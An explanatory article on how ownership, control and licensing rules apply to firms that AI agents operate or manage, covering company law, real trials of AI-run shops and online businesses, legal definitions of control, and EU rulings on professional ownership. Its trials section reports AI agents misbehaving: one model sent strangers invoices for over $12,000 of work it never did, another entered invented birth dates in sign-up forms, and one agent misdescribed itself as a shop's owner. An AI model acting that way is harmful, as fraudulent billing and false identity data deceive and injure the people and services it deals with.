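# Ownership and Control Rules for AI-Operated Firms

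## What ownership and control rules do, and what an AI-operated firm is

Ownership and control rules are laws that limit who may own or run a firm, or that require a firm to name the people who do. Most countries apply some of them to trades such as pharmacy, law, banking and gambling, and many require nearly every company to name its owners. Legislators wrote these rules for firms in which people do the work. In some businesses, software now does the work customers pay for, and in a few experimental ones it also chooses stock, sets prices and hires staff. Whether the existing rules cover such a business depends on what they attach to, and most attach to positions that company law defines.

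### Owners, directors and managers

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who set it up, so it can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders own it and elect its directors, who decide its overall direction and owe it duties of care and loyalty. The directors appoint managers to run the day-to-day business. In a small company, one person often holds all of these positions. A limited liability company (LLC), a form that many small American businesses use, has more flexible rules. Its owners, called members, agree among themselves how to run it, and can manage it themselves or appoint a manager.

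Shareholders and members have limited liability, so they can normally lose only what they put into the company. If an uninsured company with $1,000 in the bank does $50,000 of damage, the victim can usually collect only $1,000. Courts hold owners personally liable for the company's debts only in unusual cases, such as fraud. Limited liability makes it much easier to raise money from strangers, but it also gives regulators a reason to care who the investors are.

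Owning a share usually brings a vote on what the company does and a claim on its profits, but a person can have much more of one than the other. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each may direct a company while taking a small part of its earnings, and a holder of non-voting shares may receive profits without having a vote. A lender may own no shares and still have a contract that lets it veto the budget. A controller is anyone who can decide what a firm does, whether through shares or a contract, so a rule that counts only shares will miss some controllers.

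### Four kinds of rule

An ownership restriction lets only certain people own a firm, or a set share of it. In Germany only pharmacists may own a pharmacy, so a supermarket chain cannot buy one. A fitness test lets a wider group of people own a firm, but a regulator examines each candidate. For example, anyone who wants to acquire a tenth of a British bank must first satisfy the regulator about their reputation and finances.

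Disclosure rules require a company to name its beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through other companies. These rules don't exclude anyone from owning or controlling a company. A British company must report to the public register anyone who holds more than a quarter of its shares or votes. Finally, a regulator may require a responsible person, a named individual who answers for how the firm, or part of it, is run. An English pub needs a "designated premises supervisor" with a personal licence to sell alcohol, and the police and the council turn to that person when there is trouble.

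Complying with one kind of rule does not count as complying with another. The supermarket chain cannot own the pharmacy even if its directors are honest, and the pub's supervisor may have no stake in the pub.

### The case for and against restricting owners

The usual argument for ownership restrictions is that they protect professional judgement. Patients and clients often cannot tell good advice from bad, even afterwards, and an owner who wants more revenue may press professionals to recommend what is profitable. An owner who is also a pharmacist or a lawyer could lose a licence for doing so, while an investor risks only money. When software gives the advice, an owner no longer has to press each employee, because whoever sets the system's instructions can change the advice to every customer at once.

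Fitness tests and disclosure rules are aimed more at crime. A casino or a bank is useful to someone with illegal money to hide, and a company register without real names lets that person hide behind the company.

Courts also need someone to hold to account, and writers on AI-run firms put most weight on this need. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that, as a general principle, nobody should operate a business firm without being subject to duty and accountability, and neither should any autonomous system to which the law cannot apply them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split up and vanish, so the victim of a harm may not be able to tell which system caused it, let alone whose it was. They want the law to tie every action of an AI to a human principal, much as "Know Your Customer" rules make banks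 identify the people behind a transaction, and they propose that identifiable humans be required to own any company that AIs run.

Rhee disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about how much a human owner can achieve. Rhee relies on owners to write duties into the AI's mandate, approve certain matters, keep the power to remove the AI, and monitor it because third parties may sue. Arbel and colleagues expect this to leave gaps because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. They would also have the law act on the AI's own resources. Limited liability widens the gaps, because even an owner who has been identified has little to lose if the company holds very few assets.

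The standard economic objection is that ownership restrictions keep out capital and competition. A firm that cannot sell shares to outsiders has to grow on its partners' savings and bank loans. As a result, fewer firms enter the market, existing firms face less pressure on price, and some customers go without service. Economists add that professionals have financial motives too, since a lawyer who owns the firm and bills by the hour earns more by recommending more work. The objection is probably stronger for AI-operated firms, which must pay to build and test their software before they have any customers. It is much weaker against disclosure rules, which require some paperwork but don't exclude any investors. Much of the dispute over ownership restrictions is about the factual question of whether clients fare worse when outsiders own the firm.

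### Who works, who decides and who owns

People use "AI company" to mean either a chatbot's developer or a shop run by a chatbot. For ownership rules, it helps to ask separately who does the work, who makes the decisions and who owns the firm.

| Kind of firm | Core work | Day-to-day decisions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-operated | AI | People or AI | Usually people, directly or through companies |
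| AI-managed (a type of AI-operated firm) | AI | AI | Usually people, directly or through companies |
| Ownerless | People or AI | People or AI | No human being at the end of the chain |

Garfield.Law, an English law firm, is AI-operated but not AI-managed, because its software pursues unpaid debts while human solicitors remain in charge. A firm can be ownerless without using AI, for example if two companies own each other and have no other owners. Such firms are an old curiosity of company law. They used to fall idle without people to run them, but they deserve attention now because an AI manager could keep them trading.

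Luna, an AI agent, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, but does not legally own it, because a human-run startup, Andon Labs, holds the lease and employs the staff. When Sherwood News interviewed Luna, the agent accepted the title of de facto chief executive, which is a fair description, but also wrongly called itself "the AI owner of Andon Market".

### Trials of AI agents in business

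An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card over many steps without a person approving each one. Andon Labs, a company that tests models on real-world tasks, has run most of the documented trials in which an agent manages a business.

Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, dates from December 2026. Three leading models each devised and ran five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had $1,000 per business and 77 hours. They also had a US bank account, a debit card, card processing, web hosting and email, and could start more agents. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they took in $825.91 from 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing.

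OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little, though it sold nothing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost an average of $203 per business. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. The business with the highest revenue, which sold same-day funeral programmes, also had the largest loss, $503. The test lasted only three days, and many sound businesses lose money in their first week.

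How the agents handled identity may matter more to a regulator than their accounts. The trial nominally allowed no human help, yet Faisal reports that Astra asked for it 21 times and that the agents passed some tasks to a person. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Such forms are designed for human applicants, so an agent with no person to name must either stop or invent one.

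Andon Labs' two physical businesses have run for longer. The company opened Andon Market, the San Francisco gift shop, in April 2026, after committing to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtaining the permits. It gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, a $100,000 budget, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

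By September, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The $60,000 figure comes from an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that the company has said the shop is not a commercial venture, so its losses are weak evidence of what an AI-managed shop could earn if someone needed it to make money.

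It is unclear how much Luna decides on its own. The SFGate reporter thought that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions, and a clerk told another magazine that he felt almost as if he ran the store himself, next to an AI with a checklist. Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna dismissed an employee in August for chronic lateness. It had let the matter go for months and acted only after Andon Labs' staff reminded it of the employee handbook, which it had written and then lost from its memory. A regulator deciding whether the shop was AI-managed would have to determine whether the dismissal was Luna's decision.

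The company's café in Stockholm has a similar record. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, started in mid-April with $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, while baristas prepared and served the food on instructions it sent by chat. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 against sales of $5,700, and had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Start-up costs might have excused the early shortfall, but Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost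 at least as much as the café took in.

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, imposed fewer limits and got worse results. In its first trial, one model ran a live iPhone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* puts the loss at $447. The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, mostly for computing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). One of them, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it never did. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. But an agent with $300 had tried to take forty times that sum from people who owed it nothing, so a small balance sheet is a poor guide to the harm a firm can do.

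Earlier trials show AI models getting better at running small businesses. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where it lost money and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. By the end of that year the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. They do better still in simulation. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Finding real customers seems to be harder. In the December trial, Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, against about 4% for a typical human-run business.

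Nobody has yet documented an AI-managed firm of any size that supports itself. People do all the physical work in the shop and the café, so the online businesses come closer to being purely AI-operated. In every trial, a human-run company supplied the money and could stop the agent, so an ownership rule could have bound that company.

### Whether any law restricts ownership because AI does the work

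No current law appears to restrict ownership of a firm on the ground that AI does its work. Existing restrictions depend on the firm's line of business and apply to a pharmacy or a bank whether people or software serve the customers.

Some laws limit who may manage a company. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues point out. The law on other company forms is less clear. John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. He repeats the claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), written with Delaware's Secretary of State. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would create a separate company form for AI-managed firms.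 For now, an investor may buy an AI-run gift shop on the same terms as any other gift shop, and a German supermarket chain may not own a pharmacy, even one where software does all the work.

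## Defining which firms are covered and who controls them

A legislature that wants to restrict who may own AI-operated firms has to define which firms the restriction covers and who counts as controlling them. It can borrow a definition of control from company, banking or nuclear law, but it has much less precedent for defining the firms, because no existing restriction applies specifically to firms that AI operates.

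### Four ways to pick out the firms

A rule can cover every firm that carries on a licensed activity, as most existing restrictions do. Such a rule covers LawFairy, an English law firm that a rule for "AI law firms" might have missed. LawFairy checks whether people qualify for visas and sells an eligibility report for £149. Its founder, Raj Panasar, coded the immigration rules into fixed decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same answer, and he prefers not to call the system AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, still authorised the firm, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*.

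An activity test misses AI-operated firms in trades that need no licence, such as a gift shop. It also covers every traditional solicitor, which is too broad if the legislature's concern is AI. A firm can avoid the test by doing only the work that leads up to the licensed activity. LawFairy plans to refer customers who want advice on their next steps to other law firms. An unlicensed company could similarly run the software itself and leave the licensed step to a partner.

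A legislature could instead measure how much of a firm's core work goes out without human sign-off. The result depends on whether the law counts decisions or their dollar value. Suppose a firm decides 10,000 insurance claims a month. Its software settles 9,000 small claims alone, at an average of $300, and people approve 1,000 large ones, at an average of $6,000. The software decides 90% of the claims but only 31% of the money. A law that covers firms where AI does more than half of the core work would therefore cover this firm if it counted claims, but not if it counted their value.

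The firm can also avoid coverage by hiring one reviewer. Someone who works 150 hours a month and approves all 9,000 small claims spends one minute on each. Unsigned work then falls to zero, though the same software still makes the decisions. The law could ignore sign-offs by reviewers who lack the time or authority to disagree, but an inspector would have to judge that from inside the firm. If reviewers rarely overrule the software, they may not be reading the files, or the software may rarely be wrong. Inspectors would learn more by planting files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch than by measuring how often reviewers overrule the software. Unless the law defines AI narrowly, a sign-off test also covers older automation, such as an unattended car park.

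Under a management test, coverage depends on who runs the business. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create a company managed by an AI agent designated by its owner. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have to run the company and designate a new agent within 30 days, and the company would remain covered in the meantime. A management test covers a café where an agent chooses the stock and hires the staff, even if people make every drink, but not a firm such as Garfield.Law, where software works under human managers. The test therefore suits a rule about who is accountable for business decisions better than one about the quality of professional advice.

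The obvious way for a firm to avoid a management test is to appoint a human manager who approves whatever the agent proposes. The Delaware draft leaves another way, because it defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". A firm that schedules a weekly review could argue that its agent no longer fits this definition. Read literally, the definition also covers the software that runs the unattended car park. Elsewhere the draft defines "artificial intelligence" by technique, as a system that builds models from its inputs and draws inferences from them, which probably excludes LawFairy's hand-coded rules. A drafter can reduce both problems by naming the decisions that matter, such as hiring staff or refusing a claim, without referring to the technology.

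Declaration is the easiest test to administer. The founder of one of Delaware's new companies would state in its certificate of formation that an AI agent manages it and conducts its business. Anyone who signed a false certificate would risk a perjury charge, but an owner who formed an ordinary LLC and handed it to an agent would have signed nothing false. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the incentive to declare is the chance to test an autonomous company behind a liability shield. This would attract some owners whose AI manager is a formality, and it would not bring in firms that prefer not to be identified.

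The four tests give different results for the same firms. In this table, none of the firms has declared itself.

| Firm | Licensed activity | Work without sign-off | AI as manager | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawFairy | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Andon Market | Not covered | Unclear, because attendants serve the customers | Covered if Luna really makes the decisions | Not covered |
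| Claims firm with a one-minute reviewer | Covered if claims handling needs a licence | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ordinary LLC that an agent runs alone | Covered only in a licensed trade | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The activity test best suits a restriction meant to protect clients, because clients need honest advice whether a person or a program gives it. A rule meant to ensure that somebody is accountable for an autonomous business needs the management test, and should disregard human managers who almost always follow the AI's recommendations. Firms can manipulate the sign-off count too easily for it to determine who may own them, though it could trigger extra reporting. Declaration provides a useful record if the law also penalises firms that fail to declare.

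### How existing law defines control

Lawmakers usually start with a test based on voting shares, which are easy to count, and add a broader test once investors learn to stay under the threshold. American banking law developed this way. In 1956 Congress regulated companies that held 25% of the voting shares of two or more banks, or controlled the election of most of their directors. In 1970 it added companies that exercise "a controlling influence over the management or policies" of a bank, because investors could structure their stakes to avoid both tests and still direct the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) describes this history and how the Fed interprets the phrase. An investor can have a controlling influence without getting its way on every decision, and one court required only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

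For decades the Federal Reserve applied this test case by case, often following precedents that neither firms nor the public could see, as it acknowledged when it announced a new rule (Federal Reserve, 2020). The rule replaced much of the guesswork with presumptions of control, which a company can try to rebut at a hearing. The more votes a company has, the weaker the other ties needed to presume control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), a company with 5% of a class of voting shares is presumed to control the target if their dealings make up 10% of the target's annual revenue or expenses. That threshold falls to 5% for a company with 10% of the votes, and to 2% for one with 15%.

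Some contractual rights also count toward control once a company has 5% of the target's votes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023) calls these "limiting contractual rights". They generally include a right to block new lines of business, senior appointments or spending, but not a right to receive financial reports, to be consulted or to insist that the target obey the law. Even without shares, a company is presumed to control the target if a management contract gives it significant influence or discretion over the target's general management or core business decisions.

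Some banks and investors told the Federal Reserve that its thresholds for presuming control were too low and would discourage investment in technology start-ups. Other commenters feared that looser thresholds would let companies influence banks without coming under supervision. Publishing the presumptions also helps investors avoid them. The law firm Goodwin (2020) notes that formal control proceedings are rare, and that investors often treat the presumptions as bright lines and structure their deals to stay outside them. The Federal Reserve does not generally expect to find control where no presumption applies.

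British law uses a similar mix to decide whom a company must name on the public register. It covers anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or who can appoint or remove most of the directors. It also covers anyone who has the right to exercise "significant influence or control", even if they never use it, and anyone who actually exercises such influence or control. Under the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), a person who can direct a company's activities has control, and a person who can ensure that the company generally adopts the activities they want has significant influence.

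Under the guidance, a person who can block the business plan without consulting anyone probably has significant influence or control. Vetoes limited to changing the constitution, issuing new shares or winding up the company probably do not qualify, because they protect a minority investor's stake. People with no formal rights can also count, such as a founder who has sold nearly all their shares but whose voting recommendations the other shareholders almost always follow. This last test would adapt well to firms whose human managers defer to an AI.

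The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a broader definition. American law bars it from licensing a reactor to an applicant it has reason to believe is under foreign ownership, control or domination. Under the Commission's *Final Standard Review Plan on Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (1999), this includes any applicant over which a foreign interest has the power, "whether or not exercised", to direct or decide matters affecting management or operations. The plan sets no share threshold. When a company called AmerGen asked for safe harbours, meaning arrangements that would always pass, the Commission declined, citing the "perhaps limitless creativity" that goes into corporate structures. It also noted that Congress had dropped a 5% ceiling on foreign ownership from earlier drafts of the statute.

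Reviewers consider who appoints the applicant's managers, who its creditors are, and which contracts may affect control. If they find a problem, the applicant can offer a "negation action plan", which might include ending a foreign loan or giving a board member specific oversight duties. An applicant that is half foreign-owned may still qualify if, for example, only US citizens are responsible for the nuclear material.

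The law firm K&L Gates (2026) says the restriction led to the cancellation of new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, after the American partner withdrew and left the French company EDF as the only applicant. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its staff to reconsider the test. They drafted a version that would have weighed the "totality of the facts" and might have accepted majority foreign ownership, but it never took effect, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Congress then changed the law. The Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) exempts reactor owners from 37 countries if the Commission finds no threat to security or to public health and safety. The exemption took effect on July 7 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). The review for owners from other countries is unchanged.

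### Powers that a share register does not show

These definitions were written for firms run by human managers. A person controls such managers by choosing them or telling them what to do. In an AI-operated firm, someone can gain the same control by changing the software.

An agent's standing instructions function as the firm's policy. If someone adds an instruction to refuse any claim that arrives more than 30 days after an accident, the agent will start refusing such claims as soon as the change is saved. A person who can rewrite the instructions without anyone's approval has something very close to what the UK guidance calls an absolute decision right over the running of the business. An employee who enters changes on the board's orders does not have this power, so a regulator has to find out who can order the changes.

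Anyone who can retrain or replace the model can change every decision the firm makes without changing the model's instructions. The Delaware draft gives this power to the owner, who may alter the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The owner must amend the operating agreement only if the change would make the agreement's summary of the agent wrong. Applicants would also have to swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. An owner who rents a model can usually stop using it but cannot retrain it freely, while the developer may be able to replace it with a new version. The developer could therefore make that summary wrong without the owner knowing.

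Credentials such as passwords, payment tokens and signing keys let their holder act in the firm's name. Arbel and colleagues propose an AI-run company that would need a credential of this kind, a secure digital certificate, for everything it does. The law would not treat an act as the company's without it. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. The record of who can issue and revoke certificates would therefore matter as much as the share register. A thief who copied the certificate might be able to spend the company's money until someone revoked the certificate.

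In an ordinary company, an outside contractor may hold the only administrator password. The contractor has no legal authority to run the business, but the directors may be unable to lock them out. Under the UK guidance, the contractor might not count as controlling the company until they used the password to influence it, because they have no right to do so. The nuclear test covers unexercised power, so it would probably count them from the start.

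The power to cut off computing or stop the model is cruder, because its holder cannot use it to decide a claim. It becomes a means of control when the holder can set conditions, for example by threatening to suspend the service unless the firm changes its prices. The strength of the threat depends on the firm's alternatives. A firm that needs six months to test a replacement model probably has to comply, while one that can switch in an afternoon can ignore the threat.

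### When a supplier becomes a controller

Many ordinary suppliers can shut a business down without anyone regarding them as its controller. A landlord can end a shop's lease, for example, and a power company can disconnect it. The UK guidance lists suppliers, customers and lenders among the roles that do not amount to control on their own. If every model developer counted, the largest ones would appear on the register as controllers of thousands of firms, and readers would learn little about any of those firms from the entries. Where buying a stake in a firm requires a regulator's approval, a developer might need that approval for each customer. It might then give up the power to suspend a model that somebody is using for fraud, which would leave the public worse off.

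A power company can stop a claims firm from working, but it cannot make the firm refuse more claims. A model developer can, by releasing a version that applies policy exclusions more strictly, and the firm may trade for weeks before anyone notices. The UK exception has limits that could apply here. A supplier loses its protection if its role differs materially from a normal supplier's, or if supply is one of several ways it can influence the company. The guidance gives the example of a director who also owns vital intellectual property and uses it to influence business decisions. A developer with a seat on the board and the only suitable model would be in much the same position.

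This argument justifies treating some suppliers as controllers, but probably not most of them. A developer that sends the same update to all its customers is not directing any one of them, even if the update changes what they do. The case for calling a developer a controller is much stronger if it has tuned a model for one firm and can alter the tuning without the firm's consent. Much then depends on whether the firm can detect a change and return to the earlier version. A firm that can lock the version it uses and keeps a tested replacement removes most of the supplier's power.

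A cloud provider that only rents out computing can stop a firm from running but would not normally decide what the firm does. The provider looks more like a controller if it also keeps the only copy of the model, holds the firm's signing keys or owns shares. The Federal Reserve's sliding scale is one way to judge such combinations. Buying from a supplier does not by itself make the supplier a controller, but purchases that reach 10% of the firm's expenses count once the supplier has 5% of the votes. AI-operated firms may reach 10% easily, because computing can be one of their main costs, as it is at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm.

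The Federal Reserve's list of contract rights would also help identify which of a developer's terms of service suggest control over a customer. A requirement to obey the law would not suggest control, and a ban on using the model for fraud adds little to that requirement. A term that lets the developer approve each new product comes much closer to a limiting contractual right.

If a supplier does not meet the legal definition of control, the law could still require the firm to record the supplier's role. The firm would list whoever can change the model, edit its instructions, revoke its credentials, cut off its computing or stop it. A regulator would then know whom to call in an emergency, and the supplier would not have to pass tests designed for owners.

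### The invented claims firm under each definition

Suppose the invented claims firm has three shareholders, with votes in proportion to their shares. The founder holds 60% and appoints most of the board. An investment fund holds 30% and can veto the annual business plan and new lines of business. An employee trust holds 10%, and its trustees decide how to vote. The firm writes the model's instructions and keeps its own credentials. A supplier with no shares has tuned the model for the firm, can alter or suspend it without consent, and receives 40% of the firm's annual spending.

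The Federal Reserve's rule applies only in banking and only to companies, so the table treats the firm as a bank and each holder as a company. For the nuclear test, the table treats each holder in turn as being from a foreign country without an exemption.

| Holder | UK register test | Federal Reserve test | Nuclear foreign-control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, 60% | Controller | Controller | Controller |
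| Fund, 30% with vetoes | Controller | Controller | Probably a controller |
| Employee trust, 10% | Not a controller | Not on its shares alone | Probably not a controller |
| Supplier, no shares | Normally not, but arguable | Presumptively a controller if it has discretion over claims policy | Possibly a controller |

The founder and the fund are both controllers, even though the founder can outvote the fund two to one. If the fund cut its stake to 4.9% but kept its vetoes, the UK test would probably still treat it as a controller because it could block the business plan, and a nuclear reviewer would have the same reason for concern. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, however, the vetoes would no longer create a presumption of control, so selling shares would remove the fund from that set of rules without reducing its say over the firm.

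The trust holds exactly 10%, so it does not qualify for the Federal Reserve's presumption of non-control, which covers only holders below 10%. It could also be presumed to control the firm if two of its trustees were senior managers there and the Federal Reserve treated trustees as directors of the trust. An employee trust is quite likely to have two such trustees, and the rule would then treat a body with little real power as a controller.

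The supplier is the hardest holder to classify. It accounts for 40% of spending, but this creates no presumption of control while it owns no shares. The management-contract presumption might still apply, because deciding claims is the firm's core business. This depends on whether the supplier uses its access to set claims policy or only to maintain a tool that follows the firm's policy. If it bought 5% of the voting shares, the spending presumption would apply at once, although the supplier's power over the model would not have changed.

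Under the UK guidance, the first question would be whether the right to alter this firm's model goes beyond normal supply, and so falls outside the supplier exception. It arguably does. A nuclear reviewer would look at the contract, because the supplier has power over operations even if it never uses that power. The reviewer could ask for changes under a negation action plan. The firm might obtain the right to refuse updates, keep a second model ready and make one director responsible for testing both models. The supplier could then still withdraw its model, but it could no longer decide how the firm treats claims.

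## Reserving ownership for qualified professionals

The strictest ownership restrictions reserve a firm, or a majority of it, for people who hold a licence to do its work. The rules for law, medicine, audit and pharmacy differ in how much of the firm they reserve and in whom they punish.

### The rule in four professions

The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Most states have a version of Model Rule 5.4, although Arizona repealed its own in 2020, as Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules* (2024) recounts. The version in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* (2015) is fairly typical. A lawyer may not practise in a for-profit limited liability firm if a nonlawyer owns any interest in it, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to control a lawyer's professional judgement. Lawyers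 also may not share legal fees with nonlawyers, so an investor cannot take a percentage of the fees instead of shares. The narrow exceptions include allowing a dead lawyer's estate to hold shares for a reasonable time and staff to join a profit-sharing retirement plan.

A lawyer who violates the Kansas Supreme Court's *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) can be disciplined and can lose their licence. Outside investors have no licence to lose, so the rule against outside ownership works by making lawyers refuse their investment.

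Most states also restrict the corporate practice of medicine. The rationale is that a corporation cannot hold a medical licence, so one that employs doctors to treat patients is practising without a licence. The National Law Review's *Oregon SB 951, Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025) traces Oregon's ban to 1947, when the state's supreme court barred corporations from owning medical practices or employing physicians. Physicians must now own a majority of a medical corporation in Oregon, with exceptions for hospitals and certain rural clinics, according to a summary from the Oregon Legislative Assembly. California is stricter, since doctors must hold at least 51% of a medical corporation and only other licensed health professionals may hold the rest. The state treats breaches as unlicensed practice, which is a crime.

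A 2006 European Union directive lets anyone hold shares in an audit firm, but qualified auditors or approved audit firms must hold a majority of the voting rights and of the seats on the management body. If a firm stops meeting either condition, the regulator must withdraw its approval, though a country may allow it time to comply. An investor can therefore take most of the profit from a European audit firm as long as auditors keep both majorities. American states generally require licensed accountants to hold a majority of the financial interest as well as of the votes.

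German law reserves all pharmacy ownership for pharmacists and limits how many pharmacies one pharmacist can own. The licence covers a named pharmacist and named premises, and its holder must manage the pharmacy personally. The holder may add up to three branches, all in the same or neighbouring districts, and must appoint a responsible pharmacist for each. If several people own a pharmacy together, each needs a licence. A pharmacist's heirs may keep the business for at most 12 months, with a pharmacist in charge. Running a pharmacy without a licence is a crime that carries up to six months in prison.

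| Firm | Who may own it | Share reserved | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law firm under Model Rule 5.4 | Lawyers | All | Discipline of the lawyer |
| US medical practice | Doctors, and in some states other health professionals | A majority or all, depending on the state | Void contracts, court orders or prosecution for unlicensed practice |
| EU audit firm | Anyone | A majority of votes, for auditors | Loss of the firm's approval |
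| German pharmacy | Pharmacists with a personal licence | All | Loss or refusal of the licence, or prosecution |

### How the European Court of Justice justified the bans

European Union law gives companies a right to set up business in other member countries, and investors a right to buy shares there. A ban on outside owners restricts both rights. The European Court of Justice accepts such a restriction if it does not discriminate by nationality, serves an important public interest, is suited to its aim and goes no further than necessary. Most of the argument has been about whether restrictions meet the last condition.

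In 2006 the German state of Saarland let DocMorris, a Dutch mail-order company, open a branch pharmacy in Saarbrücken on condition that the company hire a pharmacist to manage it. Local pharmacists and their associations sued. In *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes and Others* (2009), the European Court of Justice found that Germany could reserve pharmacy ownership for pharmacists, and on the same day it upheld a similar Italian rule.

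The Court reasoned that medicines can do serious harm if people take them unnecessarily or incorrectly, and that the patient may be unable to tell. It added that a government may act without waiting for proof when the size of a health risk is uncertain. In the Court's view, pharmacists who own pharmacies also want to make a profit, but their training, experience and professional responsibility temper that motive, because misconduct endangers their careers as well as their investments. The Court considered that an outside owner lacks these restraints and might push employed pharmacists to sell off old stock or might cut costs in ways that affect how they supply medicines.

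DocMorris and the European Commission proposed milder rules than the ban, such as requiring a pharmacist on the premises, compulsory insurance, or inspections with effective penalties. The Court replied that employed pharmacists could find it hard to oppose the owner's instructions, and that insurance pays only after harm has occurred. It also faulted the Commission for offering general considerations without describing a specific system that would work as well as the ban.

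The second case concerned a law firm that wanted money for technology. In 2021 Daniel Halmer, a German lawyer, sold 51 of the 100 shares in his firm to SIVE, an Austrian company that was not a law firm. Halmer and SIVE had rewritten the firm's constitution so that only lawyers could manage it, members could not instruct its managers on cases, and removing a director without serious cause required a unanimous vote. The Munich bar revoked the firm's registration anyway. In *Halmer Rechtsanwaltsgesellschaft UG v Rechtsanwaltskammer München* (2024), the European Court of Justice noted that SIVE's purpose may have been only to fund "an innovative legal model based on the new technologies", but upheld the ban.

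The European Court's main reason was that an investor can influence a firm without giving it instructions. If returns disappoint, the investor may demand lower costs or a different type of client, and threaten to withdraw its money. The Court considered the threat alone enough to influence the firm, so Germany could conclude that the safeguards in the firm's constitution might fail in practice. The German court that referred the case had objected that a qualified member may also care mainly about profit and do very little work in the firm. Germany had meanwhile widened the list of possible members to include engineers, artists and boat pilots. The European Court answered that lawyers and members of comparable professions must follow rules of conduct, whereas a pure investor does not have to.

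In both judgments, the Court left each government to decide whether to restrict ownership. Several member countries let non-pharmacists own pharmacies and employ pharmacists to manage them.

### Whether the reasoning holds when software does the work

The Court's concern about employees applies more strongly to a firm that replaces them with AI, because the owner meets less resistance than the Court assumed. A pharmacist who receives an improper order can object, resign or report the owner. A language model may refuse some orders, but the owner can reword the instructions or switch to a model that complies. Such a firm has no professional whose independence needs protection, but its patients are still at risk.

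The argument that professional owners restrain themselves is weaker. Suppose a pharmacist owns a service whose software answers 50,000 questions a day about medicines. The pharmacist could probably recognise a dangerous answer on reading it, but would never read most of the answers. Pharmacy training does not teach anyone to find the one question in 10,000 that the software gets wrong. But a pharmacist who might lose a licence over the software's mistakes still has a reason to pay for testing, provided that the regulator holds owners responsible for those mistakes.

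Milder rules may also work better on software than on staff. An inspector cannot recover what an owner told an employee in private, but could require a firm to keep every version of its software's instructions, then run 1,000 test cases with and without a suspicious one. If the system recommends the owner's brand in 400 cases with the instruction and 150 without it, the difference measures the owner's influence. The Commission failed to offer a specific alternative of this kind in 2009. A firm could still show inspectors a cleaner version of its system, and the test would miss bias from training, which would not come from an instruction they could remove. A government would probably still have the discretion to prefer a ban for medicines, but the claim that nothing milder would work is harder to defend for software than for people.

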